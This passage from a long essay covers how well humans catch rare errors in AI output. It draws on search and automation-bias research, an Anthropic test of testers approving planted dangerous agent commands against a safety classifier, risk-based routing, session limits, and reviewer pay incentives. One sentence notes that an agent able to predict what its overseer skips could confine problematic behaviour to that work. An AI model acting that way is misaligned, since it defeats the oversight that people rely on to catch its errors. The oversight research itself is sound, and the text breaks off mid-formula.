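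Later work narrowed the claim. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a paper whose title gives the result: *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) report that people still did worse on rare targets in an experiment by Hout and colleagues that made key-press errors very unlikely and stopping early impossible.

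Slowing people down has not helped much either. When Wolfe's group penalised very fast answers with "speeding tickets", people took longer but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff point out that the participants may have just waited before starting to search. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) also argues against early stopping as the explanation, at least for moving displays.

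*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a stricter threshold. It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity hardly differed. The true shift may be smaller, because larger studies found smaller shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. But the shift was in the same direction for letters, luggage and medical images, and for both professionals and novices.

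Caruso and colleagues also found that telling people after every picture whether they were right makes the shift larger. This complicates the case for feedback, which helps people stay attentive during a session. When targets are rare, people nearly always learn that they were right to report nothing, which reminds them how unlikely a target is. Summaries at the end of a block of pictures had no such effect, but all the evidence on summaries came from one publication. A reviewer who sees "approved correctly" after each of 200 outputs may become more inclined to approve the next one.

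A different risk is that reviewers who get no feedback become too strict. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, they started to include borderline cases in it. Judging whether an AI's summary is misleading is more like that kind of sorting than like searching for a specific object. A reviewer who has not seen a serious error for a week might therefore begin to reject outputs for trivial faults. A written standard could also help prevent this.

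The correction experiment suggests a simple improvement for fast work, which is to hold an approved command for a few seconds so that the reviewer can take the approval back. This would catch slips of the hand, but not errors the reviewer never noticed. It would help the imaginary team less, because its members have up to 2.4 minutes per output. Fleck and Mitroff make the same point about radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and are unlikely to answer by reflex.

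### Higher rewards for rare targets

If people demand too much evidence because targets are rare, paying more for rare targets should lead them to demand less. Hadjipanayi and colleagues tried this with people who had to remember three possible targets. Half the pictures contained one of them. The most common target appeared in 70% of those pictures, the next in 20% and the rarest in 10%. Correct answers within one second earned points, and each point was a ticket in a lottery for £25 prizes.

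In one experiment, the rarest target was worth seven points, the middle one two points, and the most common a single point. The chance of a target appearing multiplied by its reward was 0.7 points for both the rarest and the most common, so someone who cared only about expected points should have looked for them equally hard. In another experiment, every target was worth two points. Unequal rewards narrowed the gap between the rarest and most common targets in both misses and speed, but people still missed the rarest target most.

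The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it was exploratory and between two separate groups of 36 people. The prize was also small. Other experiments with rewards have had mixed results. Navalpakkam and colleagues restored the detection of rare targets by deducting more points for a miss than for a false alarm and awarding more for finding a target than for correctly reporting that there was none. Won and Leber, and Clark and Gilchrist, found that prevalence still had a stronger effect than rewards. Hadjipanayi and colleagues think the number of targets may matter, since Navalpakkam's participants looked for a single simple shape and their own had to keep three objects in mind. People who check AI work have to keep many more kinds of error in mind, which is a reason to expect only a modest benefit from rewards alone.

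Reducing misses is not always an improvement, because it can increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which resemble planted errors, improved the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. A reward for catches will probably increase false alarms too if it works by lowering the threshold for reporting an error, so the employer has to decide how many extra false alarms a caught error is worth.

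Researchers have also tested motives other than money. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports a benefit from intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake. The title also mentions false feedback. Earlier experimenters had told people that they were missing more targets than they really were, which made them more willing to report a target. This method is harder to recommend, because an employer who used it would be lying to the people it relies on for honest reports.

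### Complacency and bias

In the search experiments, a suitcase comes with no claim about whether it contains a gun, whereas an AI system presents its output as finished work. Reviewers can respond to this with automation complacency or automation bias, which people often confuse. A complacent reviewer doesn't open the source document, while a biased one may open it, see that it contradicts the AI's summary, and still assume the AI is right.

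Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. Volunteers who were not pilots used a simplified flight simulator, keeping the aircraft on course and managing its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice when the system failed and step in. They caught about a third of its failures when it failed at a steady rate, and about 82% when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. Steady performance apparently encouraged them to neglect the gauges.

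When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they monitored them well even though the system's reliability was constant. In this experiment, then, people became complacent only when other work competed for their attention. This suggests that a programmer who approves commands while trying to finish a project is at more risk of complacency than a member of the imaginary team, who only checks. It also suggests that reviewing is better done as a separate job than squeezed into another one, although boredom may cancel some of the advantage.

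Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in another simulated flight in 1999. Some students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, and some had only the gauges. The researchers told them that the gauges were completely reliable and the aid was not. The few times the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the same events among students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

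The failures to respond look much like complacency, since students who relied on announcements had probably stopped reading the gauges. Following bad advice is closer to bias in the strict sense, but the researchers' next study traced those errors partly to people not considering the contrary information and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement. Complacency and bias overlap, but showing the source document helps only reviewers who look at it and trust what they find.

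The next study, from 2000, also tested an incentive. Students who expected to have to explain their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards made fewer errors of both kinds, even without a bonus. The study only showed this effect within one session.

### Better AI and less effort

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents an economic model of complacency in which a person who works with a better AI has less reason to make an effort, because the AI is more likely to be right without them. If effort falls far enough, the person and the better AI together can do worse than the person and a weaker one.

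He then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some recruiters received recommendations from an AI whose quality he varied at random. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications, were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker AI.

This result doesn't prove that good AI makes people worse at their jobs, though people often retell it that way. More experienced recruiters drove the result, so it may not hold for novices. Recruiters with the weaker AI also learned to work with it better as they went along, and some of their advantage came from that learning, not just from staying alert. The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare errors, because at the imaginary team's rate, more than nine in ten batches of 44 outputs would contain no serious error.

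The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model adjust their effort when its value to them changes, so "falling asleep", which involves no decision, is also a misleading description of what they do. This makes the finding more useful to employers, who can change what effort is worth, but less certain to recur where the stakes are different. In Wolfe's search experiment, people missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer, but missed fewer in total. Whether a better AI would also reduce the total number of missed errors depends on how sharply reviewers cut their effort and whether anything rewards them for keeping it up.

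### The 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of how people approve an AI agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

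The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which is a model that decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the two disagreed, from which one can work out the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
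| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People who behaved like these testers would add almost nothing as a second check after the classifier. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain this, but so could learning, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. A break would reduce fatigue but wouldn't change what a tester had learned to expect. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented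 late in sessions. Placing the dangerous command at a random position would help rule this out, but the post doesn't say whether the researchers did so.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. That rate doesn't show how many users read the prompts, and their settings are more revealing. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It also reports that 62% had at some point skipped permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

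The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they are probably not just too lazy to read. They may find more to disagree with in a plan, since it involves taste as well as safety. Rejecting a plan also gets them a better one and less work to redo later, whereas refusing a command usually only delays them, because the command was probably harmless. Plans also come at a natural pause, while command prompts interrupt work already under way. These differences suggest asking people for fewer, larger decisions, although we can't tell from the rejection rate how many dangerous plans they catch.

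Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using those that its safety system had flagged and that came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request from the user, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

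These users chose how to work, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks. The company advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Following that advice puts risky work in the manual group, which makes manual approval look worse. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in ordinary use. They are consistent with the experiment but cannot show what caused the difference.

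### What the testers stood to gain

The experiment is strong evidence that people who approve commands while doing other work can miss most of the dangerous ones, because every tester faced a dangerous command and the vendor could count exactly how many refused it. It is much weaker evidence of how well people could catch such commands if they had a reason to try.

Anthropic's account mentions no reward for catching the command and no penalty for approving it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose. If they thought the researchers were judging their code, they had a reason to keep going, because refusing a command would have interrupted the work. As far as they knew, coding was their main task, as flying was in the flight simulator, and nobody had told them that the test was whether they would catch the command.

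The study also doesn't separate people who didn't read the command from people who read it and failed to see the danger. If anyone who read it had a 70% chance of refusing, the careful reviewer's detection rate, then about one tester in five was reading when the command appeared. If every reader would have refused, it was one in seven. The testers' experience also matters, because a developer is more likely to recognise a destructive command. The post's text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers". Showing the same commands to similar people and asking which were dangerous would have revealed how much of the failure was a lack of knowledge.

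The post doesn't give the testers' false-alarm rate either, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity or threshold. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones from real sessions. The company called 17% "the honest number" and warned that someone who carefully approves every action might be less safe after switching to the classifier. The August study doesn't refute that warning, because it included no group asked or paid to be careful.

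Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the study, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the study. A repeat could randomly assign some testers to earn a bonus for each dangerous command they refuse and lose money for each harmless one they refuse, and assign others to do nothing but check. If the group offered bonuses caught 60% of the dangerous commands, the low catch rate in the original study would mostly reflect a lack of motive. If that group caught only 20%, employers would do better to spend their money on changing the work.

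## Deciding what people should check, how much and for how long

An employer should settle the workload before the pay, because a bonus cannot give a reviewer more time. Suppose it takes five minutes to check one of the imaginary team's outputs properly. A reviewer who works eight hours without a break can then check only 96 of the day's 200 outputs. If the reviewer catches 70% of the errors in those 96 and none in the rest, the detection rate is about 34%. A bonus may persuade the reviewer to choose the 96 more carefully, but the other 104 still go unread. The bonus could even do harm, because a reviewer who is paid for catches and also has to clear the queue may skim all 200.

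Lack of time isn't always why reviewers miss errors. In Anthropic's study, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, though they could have read a command in seconds, so they may have lacked a motive more than time. To find out which is lacking, an employer can give a few reviewers a small batch of outputs that contains known errors, with no time limit and a generous reward for finding them. The share of errors they find roughly shows the most that pay could achieve, and the time they take shows how many outputs a reviewer can check in a day.

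### Which outputs people should read

An employer can have reviewers give every output the same attention, or can route outputs by risk, using a score to decide how much human attention each one gets. The best test of routing comes from breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with screening in which an AI system first scored each examination for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the high-scoring examinations and one read the others. The system also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

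The trial took place in Sweden and randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one arrangement or the other.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (detection rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that came to light after screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in interval cancers (the last row) could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they did. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the same trial, radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Its headline is wrong about the interval cancers. If the 44% refers to the number of readings, about one examination in eight went to a second radiologist.

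The trial tested the scoring and the detection help together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also kept a human reader for every mammogram, so it provides good evidence for varying the amount of human attention but little evidence about removing it.

Routing also concentrates errors in the outputs that people read closely, which helps because people generally miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. Suppose the tenth of outputs that software rates riskiest contains 80% of the imaginary team's serious errors. That tenth then has 1,600 errors in 100,000 outputs, or 1.6% instead of 0.2%. The remaining 900,000 outputs contain 400 errors, or one in 2,250, which is so rare that few people could stay alert for them.

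The main argument for leaving routine approvals to software is that each harmless item a person has to approve uses up attention and leads them to expect another harmless one. Mitchell and colleagues propose "bounded autonomy", in which the employer specifies in advance what an agent may do without asking. Software checks whatever needs no judgement, such as whether a command stays inside a permitted folder. They also suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they relate.

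The argument against having people check only the work that software flags is that nobody sees the errors the software lets through. If the checking software and the agent are similar models, they may fail on the same cases. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine problematic behaviour to that work. The employer also loses its main source of information about the software, because nobody can tell how many errors it missed without reading the work it passed.

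Human review can also shrink without anyone deciding that it should. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, although that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", a group with much heavier signs of automation. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so automation doesn't explain all the difference.

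Two safeguards address most of these objections. People should read a random sample of what the software approves, to see what it misses. They should also read every action that would be hard to undo, such as a payment or the deletion of a database, even if the software scores it as unlikely to be wrong, because a single error could be ruinous.

### How many outputs a person can check

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

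| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests had roughly tripled, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but by the end was approving about twice as many without comment as at the start.

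A silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say. Nor did reviewers neglect AI-written changes in particular, which drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But it seems that people had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and that the extra load was handled through quick approvals and by software.

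The company's simplest measure of quality was the share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. That share declined slightly. The lost human review may have been worth little, but reverts are a poor test of its value. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, so an undiscovered security hole produces no revert. Engineers may also repair a fault with a new change. He and colleagues found no extra repairs in the two weeks after AI-written changes, but they could match repairs to changes only by author and code repository. Neither measure would show that the code was becoming harder to maintain.

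Reverts per developer also rose, by a factor of about 1.4, but their share of pull requests fell because pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.8. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out some harm. The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, and the increase in load was not part of an experiment.

An employer who wants careful checks should therefore start from how long one takes:

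outputs per reviewer per day = minutes available for review ÷ minutes per careful check.

If more outputs arrive than this allows, the employer has to hire reviewers, slow the AI down or choose which outputs get less attention. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. A depth target needs care, because reviewers could try to meet it by adding empty comments.

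Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people can learn to score well on the measure without reading more carefully. Both risks are smaller if the employer uses team averages to detect excessive workloads and leaves individual timings out of performance reviews.

### How long a session should last

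*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) says that people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray at European Union airports should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least 10. There is little evidence behind the 20-minute limit. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports an airport security expert's view that the limit probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

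Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the rule that screeners should stop after 20 minutes. On two occasions, 71 professional screeners each did an hour of simulated screening. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Detection did not fall over the hour in either group, and the breaks did not affect it. When one image in eight contained a threat, screeners raised fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes, which suggests that they had begun to need stronger evidence before reporting a threat.

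The screeners without breaks did report more stress, at 1.7 on a five-point scale compared with 1.4. They also knew that somebody was testing them, according to *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research group CASRA. People who can concentrate for an hour in a single test may not be able to do so several times a day for months.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study at a working airport. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The X-ray system occasionally added an image of a fictional weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag and recorded whether the screener caught it.

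Detection stayed steady during the longer sessions when the load was low or average, but fell with time when screeners had to inspect many images a minute. Under that load, they seemed to save effort by deciding faster and sending fewer bags for a manual search. Screeners in the long-session group were no more stressed than their colleagues and said they were more engaged, perhaps because they could choose when to stop.

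The instructions told the long-session group to stop if they felt tired, and they stopped after about 35 minutes on average. The data from the last 20 minutes of the hour therefore came mostly from people who still felt able to continue, so the study may understate the effect of requiring everyone to work for an hour.

Other airport data also link high load to falling detection. In a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez, detection held steady for half an hour at a slow pace, but above 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed two years of data from 1,482 screeners. Detection fell with time even in sessions of 25 minutes or less, and fell faster when the load was high. The effects were small, and a sample that large can reveal declines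 that Buser's sample of 22 screeners could not. Detection was also slightly better in a quiet room than at the checkpoint.

In the four-month study, differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in detection, while time on task, load, time of day and the stage of the study together explained 1.8%. Some of the variation between people reflects skill rather than stamina, but screeners also differed widely in how long they chose to work. On average, they said that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the ideal session was about 32 minutes.

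Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. For people who check AI work, a sensible limit is about 30 minutes, with permission to stop earlier without giving a reason. This extrapolates from airport screeners, who looked at about seven images a minute, whereas an AI output can take several minutes to read. The slower pace should make the work easier to sustain, but following an argument or a piece of code may be tiring in other ways. Breaks are worth having even if they don't raise detection within the hour. Screeners who took them in the one-hour simulation reported less stress, and a break did help Mackworth's observers in his two-hour watch.

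### Keeping people able to do the job for months

Airport screeners also rotate between tasks. After a session at the X-ray screen, they might search passengers or help them unload their bags. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar rotation for people who oversee AI, including between versions of a task with and without AI help. No study described here compared teams that rotated with teams that didn't, so the recommendation is based on common sense and long practice. A reviewer who moves to a new subject every week never learns which errors to expect there, so it seems better to rotate people between kinds of work on the same subject.

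If an agent works on a live system for six hours, which is longer than anyone can concentrate, Mitchell and colleagues would divide the oversight among several people. Whoever takes over needs to know what the agent has done and what looked odd, or errors can slip through during the handover. A written note and ten minutes of overlap would help. It would also help to name one person who is responsible at any given time, because two people can each assume that the other is watching.

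Over time, people may also forget how to do the work they are checking. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to find and remove growths in the bowel. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had begun to use an AI system that points out growths, but still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

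This looks like a rapid loss of skill, but the study covered only 1,443 unassisted examinations and was not randomized. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that differences in the patients, the season or an existing trend could explain the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

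| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. Of the six experienced doctors, three found growths less often afterward and three found them more often.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors did some examinations with AI and others without it during the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A doctor used to prompts might look less actively until the prompts stop. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The result for the less experienced Norwegian doctors is less certain because some of them did very few examinations in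 the last phase.

People who only review AI work could lose more skill than these doctors, who still did examinations themselves. A reviewer who checks AI-written summaries for two years may never write one in that time. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. They also propose that people sometimes record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so that its answer doesn't influence them. A reviewer can do both by completing a task unaided and then comparing the result with the AI's. These studies didn't test whether this preserves the ability to spot errors, but it would cost the employer little and show whether skills were slipping.

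Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI degrades the abilities needed to oversee it. The colonoscopy evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Theirs is a position paper, which collects remedies from research on other kinds of automation but doesn't test them together. Breaks have been tested in experiments, with mixed results, and the mammography trial indirectly supports saving attention for risky cases. The evidence for shared shifts and practice without AI is much weaker.

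The best practical argument for breaks and rotations is that they work even when a reviewer's judgement is failing, because nobody has to notice that the reviewer is tired. The airport study suggests also leaving people some choice, which is compatible with a fixed upper limit.

### A schedule for the imaginary team

Each reviewer currently reads 200 outputs a day, which leaves at most 2.4 minutes for each, even without breaks. For the first three months, the reviewers continue to read everything while software scores each output for risk. They don't see the scores, because the scores might influence what they notice. If they catch 70% of the 500 errors, they will have 350 to compare with the scores. The employer can then estimate what share of the errors was in the riskiest tenth of outputs.

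Suppose that the share is 80%. From the fourth month, the team divides its work as follows (the figures are for a full year):

| Outputs | Number | Serious errors | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest tenth | 100,000 | 1,600 | Two |
| Random sample of the rest | 100,000 | 44 | One |
| Remainder | 800,000 | 356 | None |

Each reviewer now reads 60 outputs a day. Twenty are risky ones, another 20 are risky ones that a colleague also reads, and 20 come from the random sample. The reviewer doesn't know what the colleague decided. At four minutes each, the reading takes four hours:

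| Part of the day | Time |
|---|---|
| Eight review sessions of up to 30 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Seven breaks of 10 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Writing up errors, revising the written standard and other work away from the queue | 170 minutes |

Once a week, checkers spend their time away from the queue doing the underlying task without AI. Those who finish a session early can take a longer break. Anything irreversible counts as risky, whatever its score.

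Reviewers who caught 70% of all errors would catch 1,400 a year under the old arrangement. Under the new one, two readers who each caught 70% and missed errors independently would together catch 91% of the errors in the risky group. With about 31 more from the random sample, the total would be roughly 1,490. But two readers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the actual total would probably be lower. To match the old total, the second reader has to catch slightly more than half of the errors the first one misses. If that is unrealistic, the new schedule is better only if the extra time improves each person's reading, or if 70% was never realistic for someone reading 200 outputs a day.

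The random sample shows whether the software is still sorting well. It should turn up about eight serious errors a quarter, or about 16 if the software deteriorated until only 60% of the errors were in the risky group. One high quarter could be chance, but two in a row would be a good reason to move more outputs back to human readers. This schedule leaves 356 errors that nobody looks for, and an employer who can't accept that needs more reviewers or fewer outputs.

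## Choosing what a reviewer's pay depends on

A reviewer with four minutes for each output has time to read it, but may have no reason to. Employers can only base pay on what they can observe, and they can't observe how carefully someone reads. They therefore pay for hours, outputs or caught errors, and reviewers adapt to whichever measure the employer chooses.

### Five ways to pay

The table below shows what three reviewers would each earn in a year under five pay schemes. They all have the imaginary team's original job, which is to check 50,000 outputs that include 100 serious errors. The careful reviewer catches 70 of the errors and raises 499 false alarms. The other two read nothing, and one approves every output while the other rejects them all. The rates are hypothetical, and the figures assume that the employer eventually learns which outputs were wrong.

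| Basis of pay | Careful reviewer | Approves everything | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 an hour | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 80 cents per output | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 80 cents per right decision | $39,577 | $39,920 | $80 |
| $570 per error caught | $39,900 | $0 | $57,000 |
| $50,000, less $300 per missed error | $41,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

None of these schemes pays the careful reviewer the most.

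Hourly pay gives reviewers no reason to hurry, but only pride in the work and fear of losing the job give them a reason to read the outputs. Idle reviewers still get paid if they look busy. Pay per output rewards speed, and the table understates the damage because it uses the same number of outputs for every reviewer. Someone who approves an output every ten seconds gets through 14 in the 2.4 minutes that a careful colleague spends on one.

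Pay per right decision sounds like payment for quality, but someone who approves everything is more accurate than the careful reviewer.

A bonus for each error caught gives reviewers a reason to look, but also a reason to report trivial faults as serious or to count one mistake as three. A programmer who both instructs an agent and reviews its work could even cause errors in order to find them, and bounties for red-teamers carry a similar risk. Fines for missed errors also encourage reviewers to look, but the safest way to avoid one is to reject anything doubtful. Fines also discourage reviewers from admitting mistakes, because a reviewer who realises on Thursday that Monday's approval was wrong may be able to avoid the fine by saying nothing.

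### Paying for what is easy to count

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why paying for one part of a job can damage the rest. They studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, critics of paying teachers according to their students' test scores feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

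In the model, a worker splits attention between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. An hour on either task is equally tiring. If the employer pays anything for measured results, the worker can earn more without extra effort by moving time to the measured task, and so spends all of it there. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

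It is easy to count how many outputs a reviewer processes but hard to measure how carefully they check them. An approval given without reading the output is worth almost nothing, so the model implies that reviewers shouldn't get even a small bonus for speed.

The advice assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by supposing that people enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only beyond it. The advice also assumes that attention moves freely between tasks. Real reviewers probably wouldn't abandon all care for a five-cent bonus, so the damage would be more gradual than in the model. Rewarding one task can also improve another if doing the first well helps with the second. A reviewer who has to write a clear account of each error may read more closely, so rewarding good accounts could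 improve the reading too.

An employer can also encourage a task by making the alternatives less attractive. Dropping a target for outputs per hour makes careful reading more worthwhile without adding to the wage bill. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat rules against other activities as another way to do this, and expect employers to restrict those activities most tightly where they can't measure the main one. A rule against answering email during a review session is an example.

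In their model, employers also do better by putting the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable tasks in another. One group of reviewers might check whether each citation in an AI's report exists, which is easy to verify afterwards, while another judges whether the report is misleading. The employer could then pay the citation checkers for results and give the others a fixed wage.

### The contracting paradox

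Another problem with paying for accuracy is that it costs more to motivate people to check an AI as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 and called it the human–AI contracting paradox.

A simple version of the hidden-effort model shows why. As before, p is the AI's error rate and e is the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1. Suppose that effort costs the reviewer e²/2 and catches a share e of the errors, so the final output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − e). If the employer pays a reward R for each correct output, the reviewer can expect

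R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate pR and raises the cost of effort at the rate e. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, which gives

e = pR.

At the imaginary team's error rate of 1 in 500, the employer has to offer $400 per correct output (0.8 × 500) to get an effort of 0.8. That effort costs the reviewer only 32 cents (0.8²/2).

Nearly all of that money pays for the AI's accuracy. A reviewer who makes no effort earns an average of $399.20 per output, because the AI is usually right, and one who makes an effort of 0.8 earns $399.84. Only the 64-cent difference gives reviewers a reason to read the output. At 50,000 outputs a year, the employer would pay each reviewer almost $20 million.

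The check may still be well worth doing. If a missed error costs the employer $1,000, an effort of 0.8 saves $1.60 per output on average, five times what it costs the reviewer. But an employer who could pay only for accuracy would find the check worthwhile only if each missed error cost at least about $250,000. If the AI improved to 1 error in 5,000, the required reward would rise to $4,000 per output, even though there would be fewer errors to catch.

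According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer might respond by adopting a better AI later, using it without checks and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The initiative also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. This can lower the required reward. In the imaginary team's riskiest tenth of outputs, the error rate is 1.6%, so the required reward is $50 instead of $400.

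In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier. In the model, a tool that halved the cost of effort would halve the required reward to $200, but the required reward would still grow as errors became rarer.

### How general the paradox is

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Qichuan Yin, Ziwei Su and Shuangning Li ask whether a better pay rule could avoid the problem. They prove two results about the expected payment for a task, E[W], that keeps effort above a chosen minimum.

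Their Theorem 3.1 covers pay that rises in a straight line with the number of correct outputs, for reviewers who value each extra dollar equally:

E[W] ≥ C/p,

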